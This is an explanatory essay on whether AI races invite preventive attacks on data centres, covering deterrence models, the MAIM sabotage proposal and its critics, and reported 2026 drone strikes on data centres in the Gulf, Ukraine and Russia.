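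Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* whether AGI will break the deterrence that kept the superpowers from total war. Fearon thinks it very probably won't. His engineering argument is strong, because the defender needs only one working method of retaliation, but it is weaker on how long it would take to build one. If AGI suddenly made one side's submarines easy to find, that side would need months or years to build alternatives, and Fearon accepts that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. He thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely in that period, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

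His argument also doesn't cover everything a government may care about. He says AGI could help a state take marginal territory, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A government could be certain that nobody will invade its homeland and still think it will lose Taiwan because of its rival's AI. That loss might justify sanctions or sabotage, but it is a small fraction of the stake in the model.

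### Beliefs, and ways to discourage an attack

Karl Mueller of RAND replies in the same volume that deterrence depends on what leaders believe. If Fearon is right but the government in Beijing or Washington thinks he is wrong, it may attack anyway. Mueller therefore advises the United States not to oversell the military power of AGI while its rival is nervous about it. He doubts this advice will have much effect, because AI companies have strong incentives to make large claims to attract investment.

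Mueller sorts the ways to discourage a preventive attack into three groups, each of which changes a different term in the model. A state can protect its AI projects with defences, concealment and spare capacity, which lowers *p*, the attacker's chance of success. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises *c*. Or it can reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology or being open about its plans, so that the rival expects to lose less by waiting.

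Protecting AI sites is expensive, slows the work, and may be useless if the attacker can pick an undefended site. Threats of retaliation are believable as a response to a large missile attack, but much less so to a small or deniable one. Mueller is certain that some attacks would be too limited to provoke a nuclear response, but thinks neither side can know in advance exactly where that limit lies. Threats to hit back at the attacker's own AI projects may not help either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly lose its own project if that meant destroying the leader's better one.

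Reassurance conflicts with the other two. A state can prove that it has no plans to dominate by leaving its data centres open to attack, but it then loses the protection. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a state may not need to remove a rival's fears entirely. It might be enough to keep them below the level that leads to war, by making the rival more confident that the winner would not abuse its power. In Fearon's version of the model, the rival must believe that it would keep more than a third of the stake. That is much easier to believe than a promise of equality, although the rival must still trust the state to keep its word once it is too strong to punish.

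Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put more weight on resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to prepare defences against AI-enabled attacks, regardless of who reaches AGI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience rather than threats.

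Mueller also questions whether China wants to stop American AI projects at all. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work, copy the results through espionage, and then put them to use faster. If so, bombing an American laboratory would damage China's own source of technology.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A bomb programme depends on material that is slow and difficult to make. An attacker who destroys an enrichment plant and buries the uranium has taken away something that its owner cannot copy. A trained AI model is a set of numbers, and its developer can keep copies in several places. Bombing the data centre where it was trained destroys the chips and the building, but the developer can run the model elsewhere if it has, or can rent, enough other chips. The methods used to train it also survive with the staff. (The same was true in Iraq, where the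 scientists outlived the reactor, but they had to build new equipment almost from nothing.)

An attacker would therefore have to hit many sites to achieve a long delay, and an attack on that scale would look much more like the start of a war than the bombing of one reactor did. Chip plants are a closer match for enrichment plants, because they are few, expensive and slow to replace. But the most important ones are in Taiwan and supply both sides' partners and customers. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that a government would make its country's AI research more vulnerable to a single strike by concentrating it in one secure national project.

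A short delay could help an attacker more in a close race to AGI than it helped Israel against Iraq's nuclear programme. Israel gained little except the delay itself, whereas a state that set its AI rival back six months might use the time to reach AGI first. If the first state to reach AGI does stay ahead, a short delay could benefit the attacker as much as a permanent one.

Progress in AI is also hard to observe. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and satellite images can show an enrichment plant growing, but images of a data centre don't show what its computers are doing. In the volume from RAND and Perry World House, Vaynman and Volpe explain that civilian and military uses of AI are often almost identical, so outsiders can't tell them apart without access to code and data that no government wants to reveal. There is also no agreed sign that a state is about to reach AGI, equivalent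 to having enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

Such doubt should make a cautious government less willing to attack. Suppose the declining state loses everything if its rival makes the breakthrough, and keeps the whole stake if it doesn't. With the same numbers as before, attacking is worthwhile only if the state thinks the breakthrough is more than two-thirds likely, even with no nuclear risk. But leaders who fear destruction need much less certainty. They may also believe they are already late, because the best evidence of a rival's breakthrough could be its consequences. In the same volume, Kreps expects this long period of ambiguity to be more dangerous than the arrival of AGI. Vaynman and Volpe are a little more hopeful, because companies have commercial reasons to announce what their systems can do.

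The greatest difference is that the two leading AI states have nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. But it adds that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. A government might take the same risk if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

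In September 2026 a report by the think tank CNAS proposed that Washington consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China were close to reaching AGI first, as summarised in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). The proposal includes preventive strikes before China has AGI, in case it makes a surprise breakthrough. It isn't government policy, but Chinese planners may find it hard to tell how seriously US officials take it.

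The American decision of 1964 suggests that such an attack is more likely during a war that began for another reason. President Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked strike on China's nuclear sites, but agreed to seriously consider destroying them if the two countries started fighting over something else. Mueller similarly argues that in a war over Taiwan, whatever had started it, either side might attack the other's data centres to weaken it or put pressure on it. Leaders who would never start a war to stop an AI project might be much more willing to attack one if they were already at war.

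## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race to superintelligence. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging its AI projects, and the expectation of this response discourages anyone from making the bid. Most researchers who study preventive attacks on AI projects want to make such attacks less likely, rather than use the threat of them as a deterrent.

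The idea of threatening to attack data centres predates MAIM. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an international moratorium on frontier AI, and said its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His threat was meant to enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM in its simplest form requires only that each government understands what the others would do.

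### The argument and the ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a government whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and the system may threaten people everywhere if it doesn't. A government that believes this will try to disable the project before the rival can finish it. The rival can foresee this, so it should expect to lose the project and be less willing to start it.

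The argument depends on how large a gap opens between the two states. If the runner-up stays a few months behind and those months make little difference, it has no reason to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Research might then speed up so much that a lead of a few months became an overwhelming advantage.

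Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder starts with espionage to find out what the rival is building, followed by covert sabotage, overt cyber attacks, and then kinetic attacks on data centres. They think kinetic attacks would probably be unnecessary, but they place "broader hostilities" above them on the ladder, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI or climbs existing escalation ladders between great powers.

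Those existing ladders lead to nuclear war. Kahn considered the line between conventional and nuclear weapons the most important limit in war, but the MAIM ladder doesn't mark it. The paper warns that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. It presents MAIM as a second vulnerability the great powers share, alongside their vulnerability to each other's nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to stop sabotage from turning into war:

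- Governments should explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyber attack on a training site for the start of something larger.
- They should improve their cyber weapons, to have an alternative to missiles.
- They should build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people.
- They should accept inspections or other forms of transparency, so that nobody destroys a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot.

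The balance also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a side that felt protected might be more willing to strike first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, similarly asks states not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a government that wants MAIM to work should not give its AI companies the highest level of cyber security, because rivals need to be able to spy on their projects and sabotage them. Criminals and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses.

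### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear-armed states can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

| | Nuclear MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | The destruction of the other's society | Damage to the other's AI project, and possibly more |
| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival finishes its project |
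| How visible the trigger is | Warning systems can usually detect missiles in flight | Outsiders have to infer progress in research |
| Whether the victim knows who did it | Usually | Perhaps not, if the attack is covert |
| Whether the victim can recover | Not for decades, if at all | Probably, within months or years |
| Whether the victim can retaliate | Yes, with the forces that survive | Yes, with its whole nuclear arsenal |

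In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD effective. They find that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible violation, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful: a surviving ability to retaliate, retaliation that works, and weapons that stay under their owner's control.

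Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the parallel with MAD was a teaching aid, and that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. Under MAIM, a state disables a project because the project itself is threatening, so it doesn't have to wait for an attack or identify an attacker. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions have often been strained.

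This fairly answers the complaint that MAIM fails to copy MAD, but it does not make MAIM as stable as MAD. Mazarr argues that the proposal inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first. MAIM works only if both sides remain able and willing to strike first. The comparison with Iran is also weak evidence about a conflict between the United States and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

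### Finding the red line

David Abecassis tests the proposal against the general theory of deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the essay gives his own views.) He sets out seven conditions for deterrence to succeed:

1. The target can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
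3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It has the means to carry out its threat.
5. It has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the target would gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the red line, with thousands of AIs designing their successors. Abecassis doubts that this satisfies any of the first three conditions. Companies hand over research to AI gradually, so a rival may never see a moment that clearly justifies an attack. The line also comes very late. If automated research led quickly to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, a government that detected it would have almost no time to act.

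In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold makes four points about spying on a rival's AI progress. First, spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had developed with far less computing than its American competitors used. Second, progress may come in bursts, too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Third, development takes place at many sites in many companies. Fourth, spying is provocative, because an agent who can check a rival's progress can usually steal its work too.

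Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. A government might miss a real breakthrough, or it might see a rival buying chips for an ordinary national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Even a fairly accurate intelligence agency could easily raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has begun fully automated research, and that the agency would report 90% of real cases but also raise the alarm in 20% of innocent ones. In 1,000 such situations, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong.

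Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested where that threshold lies.

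The first reply is only partly convincing. Governments would fear a hidden breakthrough anyway, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage one is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report, a problem similar to Sagan's commitment trap. The second reply depends on forecasts that nobody can yet check. The third is right that vague threats can deter, but they may also leave companies unsure which kinds of research are safe from sabotage.

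Transparency would help, but it isn't clear how states would achieve it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't threaten to punish what it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and build up to verification, for example by tracking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They describe this work as early but promising. The proposal is therefore weakest at the start, when states would have to rely on espionage.

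Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Foreign governments could monitor these activities far more easily, but the earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits and expose more targets. For example, a state might attack a chip plant in Taiwan on principle, long before anyone had built a dangerous AI.

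### Would the threat stop a determined state?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), argues that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or continues and is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Suppose that finishing the project first is worth *G* to a state, that trying costs it *C*, and that sabotage stops the project with probability *s*. Count the value of giving up as zero. Trying is then worth (1 − *s*)*G* − *C*, so the threat deters the state only if

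*s* ≥ 1 − *C*/*G*.

If *G* = 10 and *C* = 1, sabotage must have at least a 90% chance of working. If the state expects superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance and values it at 100, the required chance rises to 99%.

There is little reason to think sabotage is that reliable. A developer can go back to a saved copy of its model after an attack on the training process. Abecassis cites an estimate that Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but espionage, cyber attacks and even kinetic strikes only slowed AI development and never stopped it. He admits that this is a limited sample, and players' guesses about what sabotage could do are not evidence that it would fail.

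Two things could make a less reliable threat sufficient. The first is a better deal for a state that gives up. If its rival also stops and the two share the benefits of slower progress, giving up may be worth *B*. The second is the danger of war. If carrying on adds a risk *r* of a nuclear war that would cost 1,000, the condition becomes

*s* ≥ 1 − (*C* + *B* + 1,000*r*)/*G*.

With *G* = 10 and *C* = 1 again, either an offer worth 4 or a 0.4% risk of nuclear war lowers the required chance of success from 90% to 50%. A government could therefore make up for unreliable sabotage by offering restraint or by raising the risk of nuclear war. The second option makes MAIM a form of brinkmanship.

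Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion without algebra. He separates deterrence by denial, which makes the unwanted action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm whoever takes the action, even if it succeeds. MAIM begins as denial, but if sabotage can only cause delays, the deterrer will be tempted to attack other things that its rival values. He thinks such attacks would be much more likely to get out of control.

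Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a state completely. The threat could push companies away from the riskiest methods, above all fully automated research. A state that protected its projects would have to divert money and time from AI. If it refused all negotiation and hardened its sites despite repeated warnings, other governments would have good evidence of hostile intentions and could consider how to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state expecting such a response would race regardless of the consequences.

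By this last argument, defence could easily look like aggression. A company may protect its data centres because criminals keep attacking them, or because a foreign government has just damaged one. Under MAIM, precautions taken after one act of sabotage could become a reason for more sabotage.

### Attacking a nuclear-armed rival

A saboteur also has to believe that it can attack without starting a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney interpret the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review as a warning that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. They think China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case they would be deterred from sabotage.

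Hendrycks and Khoja's own example supports this objection. They say that no rival has brought down the American power grid by cyber attack, although the United States has never said exactly which attacks would provoke retaliation. If the vague threat of nuclear retaliation explains this restraint, it should also discourage attacks on the power supply of American data centres. That would make some of the sabotage MAIM relies on less believable as a threat.

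Small, covert attacks would avoid much of the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since a company that expects its work to go wrong has less reason to try, whoever is responsible. But they also say that a state can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An attack can't easily stay covert and also give that warning. If Blue's engineers think they have a faulty cooling system, they will repair it and carry on, and Blue's government won't learn that it crossed Red's line. If Red admits what it did, Blue receives the warning but also has someone to punish, and may find out how Red got in.

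According to Mazarr's later summary, the RAND commentary argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centres that give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, on companies with poor security, and on a fragile supply of chips. Both could be right, because hitting a few sites might delay one training run without keeping a rich country out of AI for years.

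The choice of weapon also affects how the victim interprets an attack. China built its intercontinental missiles to carry nuclear warheads. American officers who saw one coming would have little reason to assume it carried a conventional warhead aimed at a data centre. The fourth rung of the MAIM ladder could therefore look like the start of a nuclear attack.

Rehman and colleagues fear that each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think this describes the race to superintelligence itself, and that MAIM would calm it by giving governments agreed steps and channels for communication. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive, because they see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor and its rivals as defending themselves. That may be a good moral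 argument, but it will have little effect on escalation unless the state under attack accepts it.

### Delaney's three premises

Delaney turns the argument into a chain of three claims and estimates how likely each one is. He assumes that the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur. He notes that the roles could be reversed, and that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage because it can't compete in AI.

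- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). Chinese intelligence will be watching closely, but many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, and nuclear weapons would be hard to neutralise even with it.
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%). The stakes would be very high, but China would fear escalation, and might hope to copy American advances instead.
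- If both happen, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, but politicians may find it humiliating to give in.

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Each estimate assumes that the earlier premises hold, so they can be multiplied even if the premises aren't independent, though Delaney describes them as largely independent.

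The same numbers imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) of failure, in which China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. This would not necessarily lead to war, let alone nuclear war, because the attacks might all be cyber attacks and the United States might repair the damage and carry on. But of the outcomes in Delaney's estimate, this is the one in which a nuclear crisis is most likely.

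Delaney's list of possible attacks starts with cyber attacks, covert sabotage, assassinations of researchers and conventional missile strikes. It also includes tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear explosions that could ruin electronics across the continental United States. He considers the nuclear options much less likely than the milder ones and expects China to start with the mildest, which would leave time to negotiate. But few other attacks could damage many scattered data centres at once, as a few high-altitude explosions could. A state that found its other attacks too weak would therefore have a military reason to consider such explosions.

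The 25% figure is a flawed measure of whether MAIM would work because it leaves out the best outcome for deterrence, in which everybody takes the threat seriously and so nobody attacks. The second premise requires actual attacks, so it would be false if the United States quietly slowed down for fear of sabotage, even though MAIM would have succeeded. Delaney does recognise that the United States might not race, at least visibly, if it expected to be attacked and then to give in.

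He also separates whether MAIM will happen from whether anyone should want it. Whether it is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the chance of making superintelligence safe, and how one feels about a future shared between the United States and China. People who think a rushed superintelligence would probably kill everyone may accept a considerable risk of war to delay it, but others will not accept that risk because they think superintelligence is easy to make safe or that a nuclear war would ruin humanity's long-term future.

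### How the same sabotage could lead to crisis or agreement

Suppose a company in Blue puts thousands of AI agents to work on AI research. Red's spies find out, but can't tell how closely people still supervise the work. Red secretly damages the project.

On the path to a nuclear crisis, Blue works out that Red was responsible for the sabotage. The company recovers its model from a saved copy and moves the work to protected sites that Red can't see into. Red takes the secrecy as proof that Blue is seeking dominance. Red's AI companies have kept working, so Blue decides that Red wants to overtake it. Red next attacks the power supply of several sites, and the blackout spreads to a military base. As in Posen's account of conventional war, Blue can see the damage but doesn't know the motive. It fires conventional missiles at the Red bases it holds responsible. Red fears for its command systems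 and moves its nuclear launchers out of their garrisons, and Blue has to decide whether this is a precaution or preparation for an attack.

In the path where deterrence holds, Red halts its own automated research before it acts against Blue. It tells Blue privately what it has done and why, and offers to let Blue inspect its largest sites if Blue does the same. Blue's leaders are furious and have lost several months of work. But they can check that Red isn't using the time to get ahead, so they accept a limit on automated research, and neither side attacks a power station.

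Which path follows depends on whether the victim believes the saboteur wants to preserve a balance or to take the lead. Delaney's analysis supports this. He expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while racing ahead with its own, but thinks that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own work too. The commitment problem makes it hard for the victim to believe that the saboteur only wants a balance, and inspections can reassure Blue only if they would reveal a secret Red project in time.

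Beliefs about what AGI would give the first state to build it also matter. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants discussed what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. How seriously they considered options that could undermine crisis stability depended on what they thought a first-mover advantage would mean. In the volume from RAND and Perry World House, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent (see Kreps and colleagues). Inspections and promises would need to reduce this fear above all.

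Game theory can express the difference between the two paths. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement lasts only while someone can enforce it. If each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, perhaps because it fears losing control of its own AI, the game is a stag hunt. Trust is then enough to sustain an agreement, and threats of sabotage may do more harm than good by reducing that trust.

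Published models, including RAND's Prisoner's Dilemma study, focus on the AI race itself. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* connects MAIM with *The Manhattan Trap*, which used game theory and concluded that a race to superintelligence would threaten international stability even more than the nuclear arms race. These models help to explain why states might want a way out of the race, but not whether sabotage would provide one. That depends on facts about detection, repair and retaliation that no one has measured.

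### Restraint and resilience as alternatives

Mazarr, by contrast, expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields long before others. Scientific discoveries will still have to be tested, and new weapons built in factories. If he is right, no government will face a single moment when it must attack or accept permanent defeat. He worries more about separate dangers, such as an AI system that causes harm on its own or a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen.

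His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence on the other's progress and on AI accidents and misuse. Each would keep investing in AI, so that it never fell far enough behind to panic. Most importantly, each would make its society and its AI industry harder to cripple, by dispersing, hiding and defending data centres and by preparing to operate through disruption. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for the promises to be enough on their own.

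Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM give governments opposite advice about data centres. Mazarr wants states to hide and protect them, so that nobody can gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja think an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. Which of them is right depends largely on how quickly a lead in AI could become decisive. A state can tolerate a rival with protected data centres if a lead grows slowly, but if the lead could become overwhelming within months, the state may soon be unable to stop that rival.

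Economists disagree about this too. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes one view in which competitors copy and invest until the leader's advantage erodes, as with earlier technologies, and another in which AGI lets the leader entrench itself permanently. The study criticizes the debate for often relying on competing intuitions, without a shared way to tell a temporary lead from a lasting one.

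The AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller emphasises resilience and is meant to avoid relying on either view. Under it, the United States would put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and keep as many options as possible for later, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. It draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an economic reason for resilience. He compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that copes well with failures may come out ahead even if it doesn't have the most advanced system.

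Vaynman and Volpe propose a more cooperative approach, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The standards could reduce the false alarms that worry Arnold, since a rival would be less likely to mistake a commercial data centre for a weapons project. They would do little to reassure a state that feared the commercial project itself.

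Resilience has a serious weakness if one nuclear power can't keep up in AI. Mazarr's advice to keep investing in AI is practical for the United States and China but much less so for Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, keeping Russian hackers out of American data centres would make the centres safer from sabotage but could leave Russia with only more dangerous options.

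## Strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia in 2026

The debate about MAIM mostly concerns a state that attacks data centres to stop a rival's AI project. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres for other reasons, in wars that were already under way. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British group that monitors the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October. The attacks show how governments behaved after losing valuable computing sites, which researchers previously had to study through games and surveys, but they are not good evidence about whether fear of superintelligence could start a war.

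### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. In March, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, all owned by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, by Connor Martin, reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that water from the fire-suppression systems damaged equipment. In September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored at two of the sites and nowhere else. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

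Iran has since used the threat of more strikes as a deterrent. In mid-October its security chief warned that data centres, and the undersea cables connected to them, would be targets if the fighting resumed. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus originally meant to cover ten square miles. Martin notes the project is reportedly under review. If its developers shrink or move it in response, Iran will have changed where AI companies build without attacking the campus.

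Any American response to the attacks on Amazon is hard to separate from the bombing of Iran, which was already under way. The United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with their non-proliferation obligations. That promise may not have covered Iran, because the IAEA's board found in June 2025 that Iran was not complying. But American policy allows nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", and damage to three commercial sites abroad, most of whose customers could carry on elsewhere, fell far short of that. American nuclear restraint after the Gulf strikes is therefore only weak evidence that a state would show restraint after a more serious attack.

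### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

By September 2026, more than four and a half years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, each country was trying to cut off the other's energy. Ukraine was bombing Russian refineries. According to bne IntelliNews, Putin ordered massive strikes on Ukraine's power grid and explicitly tied them to the refinery campaign. Both sides were also attacking communications. PBS (2026) reported that Ukraine had hit two satellite communications centres in Russia in June.

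On 23 September a Russian attack damaged a data centre in Kyiv and disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that a strike on 25 September damaged a site belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. The next day Russia hit a data centre run by Cosmonova, and several television channels went off the air. The Russian technology site CNews (2026), citing claims by Russia's Defence Ministry, lists other targets in September and early October, including sites used by Vodafone, the cloud company De Novo and a bank.

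Russia's Defence Ministry said it was attacking data centres because they "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". A day later it posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!", which suggests that it also wanted to disrupt civilian life. Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia was looking for new ways to pressure Ukraine after its battlefield offensives had failed. Russia could have had both military and civilian targets in mind, since armies and households often use the same networks.

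The strikes caused many local failures but did not disconnect Ukraine. The country's internet runs through many separate sites, and Samuel Bendett, an American expert on Russian military technology, said Russia would have to hit a hundred of them continuously to have a large effect. Ukraine also keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). The named targets were mostly telecoms, internet and cloud companies, so the strikes harmed communications much more than AI development.

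Ukraine responded first by deciding, on 25 September, to protect its data centres better. Two weeks later it began to attack Russia's.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VK

Ukrainian drones hit sites belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and VK within eleven days. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, along with taxi, delivery and cloud services. Sberbank is the country's largest bank and, with Yandex, its leading developer of AI. VK owns VKontakte, the Russian equivalent of Facebook.

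| Date | Place | Owner | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Site stopped completely |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Site damaged |
| 11 October | Vladimir region | Yandex | Site shut down completely |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | Building damaged; the bank said its services were normal |
| 18 October | Leningrad region | VK | VK said its services were working; users reported disruption |

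UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* adds a Federal Tax Service site to the October targets. The Ukrainian state backs the outlet, but the article relies heavily on the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," Zelensky said after the first one. But they had much larger effects than the Russian strikes. On 8 October banking services, many retail websites and the website of Russian Railways became unreachable. Fortune reported lasting disruption to Yandex's voice assistant and several AI chatbots, and arbitration courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings. Serhiy Petrenko, who used to run Yandex's Ukrainian business, estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in or around Moscow, according to the Kyiv Independent. Russia also requires companies to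 store data in the country, so they could not keep copies abroad as Ukraine had done.

Russian services recovered faster than some experts expected. In October most experts predicted that repairs would take months or years. Companies had restored most services by 11 November, although full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The damaged sites had held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. Yandex said it had restored about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

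These figures help show whether sabotage could hold back a rival's AI. Delaney's estimate for MAIM assumed attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Here, open attacks on a handful of sites may have led to repairs of about that length in a country that struggles to buy chips. But six months of repairs need not set research back by six months, because a developer can move its work elsewhere in the meantime.

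The Balakovo strike was probably the most dangerous of the five. The data centre, still under construction, was due to house Russia's biggest supercomputer from 2027. It stands next to a nuclear power plant and a hydroelectric plant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026). The drone attack on the city killed one person and damaged several residential buildings, the regional governor said in a statement quoted in The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). None of these reports describes damage to the nuclear plant. But drones that can hit homes by mistake could also have hit the plant, and Russia's leaders would then have had to decide whether Ukraine had meant to.

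### What happened to Yandex's supercomputers

Yandex trains its language models partly on three supercomputers called Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov are at Sasovo and Galushkin is at Vladimir, according to the Russian site ServerNews (2026). Together they reach about 50.4 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations a second) on a standard test, according to iXBT (2026) figures. About two-thirds of that capacity was at Sasovo, so Ukraine's first strike put most of Yandex's known supercomputing at risk.

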